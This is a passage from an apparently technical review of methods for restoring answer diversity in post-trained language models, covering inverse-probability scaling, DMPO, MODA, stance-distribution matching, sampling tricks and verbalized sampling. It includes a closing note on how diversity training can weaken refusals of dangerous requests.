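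Inverse-probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each answer's reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. Suppose A and B are both correct outcomes, and of eight answers, six reach A, one reaches B and one is wrong. Each A answer then gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the B answer gets 1/0.125, or 8. The group's average is 2, so GRPO reinforces B and discourages A, even though A is correct. In the idealised theory, this continues until each outcome's share of answers is proportional to its original reward, which here means half for A and half for B.

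The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known list of valid explanations. They measured the share of each list that the trained model produced.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, and they reflect real variety because only valid explanations count. But 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and a floor on the estimated frequency. With groups of four answers, the method reached only 17.6%. At the best floor, doubling the group size from 16 to 32 cut the result to 25.6%, and doubling it again raised it to 42.2%, so a developer could not easily predict which setting would work.

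The drug results call for more caution, because much of the reported advantage in one task, ALL-AMIDE, may come from a weak baseline. Sinha and colleagues' baseline, a standard method, found about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues' version of it found 100 within about 1,400 evaluations, in a task with the same name and threshold.

Inverse-probability scaling also needs outcomes that repeat. If all eight poems in a group differ, each has a frequency of 1/8, every reward grows eightfold, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. A developer would first have to sort the poems by idea. Even with clear outcomes, the routes to them can narrow, as in Sinha and colleagues' small grid, where the learner used only some of the routes to each end point.

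### Matching rewards within a group

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) add a second term to the GRPO loss, a method they call Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). Within each group of sampled answers, they give each answer a target share that grows exponentially with its reward, so answers with equal rewards have equal targets. They calculate the model's current shares from each answer's average log-probability per token. The added term penalises the squared difference between the current and target shares.

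The tests used hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few come close to the best. The score compares each solution with one from a standard solver and gives invalid solutions zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems in text, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems in images, compared with 38.4%. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

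DMPO thus improved quality, but the evidence that it preserved variety is indirect. The scores measure how good each solution is, not how many different solutions the model can find, and the model's entropy was lower than under GRPO. Li and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as a sign of confident, structured reasoning, which may be right but does not show that the model kept its variety.

They also overstate their theory, claiming that a strong enough matching term would make the model sample answers in proportion to their exponentiated rewards. But the method matches the average log-probability per token, so two equally good answers of 100 and 200 tokens, each averaging −0.3, would both meet the target perfectly, even though the shorter one is e^30, or about ten trillion, times as likely.

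### Training one model to play several roles

In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), mode-conditioned training (MODA) makes variety something that a user can switch on. During training, the model answers each request six times, with system instructions that tell it only that it is role 1, role 2 and so on. The reward has three parts:

- a quality score from a reward model;
- a bonus for distance in meaning from the *nearest* of the other five answers, so that one unusual answer cannot earn a bonus for five near-copies;
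- penalties for excessive length, a change of language or faulty formatting.

An answer gets the distance bonus only if it passes a quality threshold, which depends on five answers the original model gave to the same request. After training, users include the role instructions when they want a range of answers and leave them out when they want only one.

The trained Qwen3-8B produced 40 different shades when asked 100 times for a shade of blue, while the original produced 18. The next table shows average embedding distance and quality before and after training. Each benchmark measures quality on its own scale.

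| Task | Reasoning off: distance | Reasoning off: quality | Reasoning on: distance | Reasoning on: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (open-ended requests) | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience (ideas for new papers) | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

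Quality fell in five of the six comparisons, and on PreScience the loss brought little extra variety. On a further set of open-ended requests, distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48 with reasoning off and from 0.14 to 0.91 with it on. The paper's quality figure for this set is accuracy on general tests without the roles, so it does not measure the quality of the varied answers. A distance of 0.91 means a similarity of 0.09, roughly what Jiang and colleagues found between answers to entirely different requests. The embeddings may not be comparable, but a distance that large could mean that some answers were off the subject.

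One of the paper's examples shows how a new pattern can replace the old one. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, but four had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

In ordinary use, without the roles, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with reasoning off, mostly because of gains on two multiple-choice tests. With reasoning on, the average rose by one percentage point, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

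### Setting a target, and who chooses it

Stance-distribution matching, from Dierking and colleagues, lets a developer specify how often each perspective should appear. Ordinary RLHF gives perspective s some share p_RLHF(s), and the developer wants q(s). The method adds a penalty with weight w for the divergence between the model's shares and the target. The ideal result is

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − a) · q(s)^a, where a = w/(w + β)

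Suppose RLHF alone would give one side 99.99% and the target is an even split. With β = 0.01 and w = 1, the method gives about 52% to 48%. With w = 0.01, it gives 99% to 1%. Within each perspective, the answers keep the proportions that RLHF would have given them, so the method can bring back a missing viewpoint, but the answers expressing it may still all sound alike.

A judge model rates each sampled answer on a scale from 1 to 7 between two opposing poles. Dierking and colleagues made two trial runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one value and set a target distribution for a second value. The rewarded side came to dominate as usual, with 97% and 91% of default answers. On the second value, divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The researchers did not test whether the models remained steerable.

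The trial runs also pooled the ratings over all relevant questions. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest, so someone who asked a single question many times would see no variety.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* used supervised fine-tuning to train the four models from its survey comparison on individual people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Training on people's programs also moved the models towards the human level, whether they started out too uniform or too varied.

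Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model's answers more repetitive. Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level on the surveys, but fine-tuning on a little data raised its ratio to 2.22 on one of them, and more data brought it back down. The increase occurred partly because fitting errors tend to add repetition. If people split evenly between two answers and a model learns a 60–40 split from a small sample, two of its answers will match 52% of the time instead of 50%, whichever answer it overestimates.

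SFT removed most of the variety from the Think line of Olmo 3, but two related models wrote the training examples for that stage, while the survey answers came from thousands of people. Fine-tuning reproduces the variety of its data, so its main drawback is the need to collect enough answers from the right people.

Someone has to choose which people a model should match. One of the surveys contains responses from 1972 to 2024, and a model that matched all of them would not reflect the opinions of any particular year. Dierking and colleagues' two targets involve similar judgements. Both targets gave no weight to the neutral midpoint of the scale, so balanced answers counted as errors, and one put half its weight on the two most extreme positions. The researchers leave open how developers should choose such targets.

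Methods without an explicit target still have an implicit one. MARA's target is equal shares among answers above a threshold, and the target of inverse-probability scaling is shares in proportion to reward. If one excellent answer earns a reward of 1 and ten mediocre ones earn 0.3 each, proportional shares give the excellent answer only 25%. Ordinary RLHF also has a target, set by the reward, the reference model and β. Users can at least dispute a specific target when it is stated explicitly.

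### What sampling and prompting can recover

Raising the temperature requires no extra training, but it affects every token, including those where variety is harmful. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of being a mistake at temperature 1. About 18% of such answers then contain at least one mistake. At temperature 1.5, each token's chance rises to about 1%, and 86% of answers contain at least one.

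Min-p sampling reduces this damage by removing tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, all four continuations of "So long and thanks for" remain. But if one token has 99.99% of the probability and a single alternative has the rest, min-p removes the alternative, even if the temperature is raised to 3. Min-p makes high temperatures safer where there are several plausible tokens, but it cannot add variety where one token has nearly all the probability. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested still gave very similar answers with min-p.

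Verbalized sampling changes the request instead. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and the user can keep the whole list or draw one joke from it. They argue that raters' preference for familiar text makes one typical joke dominate when the user asks for a single joke. When the user asks for five, the typical response is a list of five, so the user gets several jokes. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests, with no loss of safety or factual accuracy, and more capable models gained more.

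The model has to write five answers to supply one, which adds a lot of text when the answers are stories. It may also give much the same list each time, so ten requests may produce fewer than 50 different jokes. The model writes the probabilities as text too, and they may not match how often it would tell each joke.

The same weights give a different distribution of answers for every prompt, so a joke that almost never appears when someone asks for one joke may often appear in a list of five. This may explain how these gains are possible even though Karouzos and colleagues concluded from switching off written reasoning that the narrowing lies in the weights and cannot be undone at inference.

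The pessimistic view holds for anyone who just draws more samples from the same prompt. It also holds where training has damaged how a model responds to instructions, as it had in Dierking and colleagues' Llama models before further training on recognising viewpoints repaired the damage. Prompting also helps little with a hard mathematics problem if the user cannot name the missing solution.

Verbalized sampling and similar prompts work when the model can still produce good alternatives and the user can ask for them, at least in general terms. In an experiment in *Forty Shades of Blue*, the numbered role prompts alone raised variety much less than the full method, whose embedding distance was 77% higher. The training supplied no outside answers to copy, so much of the extra variety must have come from abilities that the original model already had but the prompts alone did not bring out.

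A higher diversity score does not prove that the lost answers have returned. If post-training left 38% of a base model's diversity and a prompt doubled it, about a quarter would still be missing. The new variety may also be noise, like much of what Murthy and colleagues got by changing their prompts. A prompt can also damage the answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* found this with String Seed of Thought, which asks the model to write a random string and use it to choose an answer. On NoveltyBench, quality dropped from 4.90 to 0.46, and embedding distance fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.24. To show recovery, a tester would need to find, in the new output, specific good answers that the base model gave and the trained model had stopped giving.

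### When narrowing should be left alone

Some questions, such as when Albert Einstein was born, have only one correct answer, so spreading probability over other answers only adds errors. MODA's users can leave the roles out for such questions. MARA and inverse-probability scaling do no harm if the checker gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, but they are risky if a reward model scores a wrong date above zero.

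A problem with a single correct answer can still have several methods of solution. On hard problems, a developer can let the model converge on one final answer while preserving variety in its methods, for example by keeping the model close to its original distribution on prompts it rarely solves.

A model should vary even less in whether it refuses dangerous requests. If it refuses 99% of the time, it has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 attempts. If it refuses 99.99% of the time, that chance is 1%. Sinha and colleagues warn that training for more diverse answers can preserve undesirable ones if the reward does not penalise them enough. For example, if a reward model scores a refusal at 1 and a harmful answer at 0.05, inverse-probability scaling would train the model towards giving the harmful answer in about 5% of attempts. Ordinary training with β at 0.01 would train it towards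 making the harmful answer e^95 times less likely than the refusal, if the two start out equally likely.
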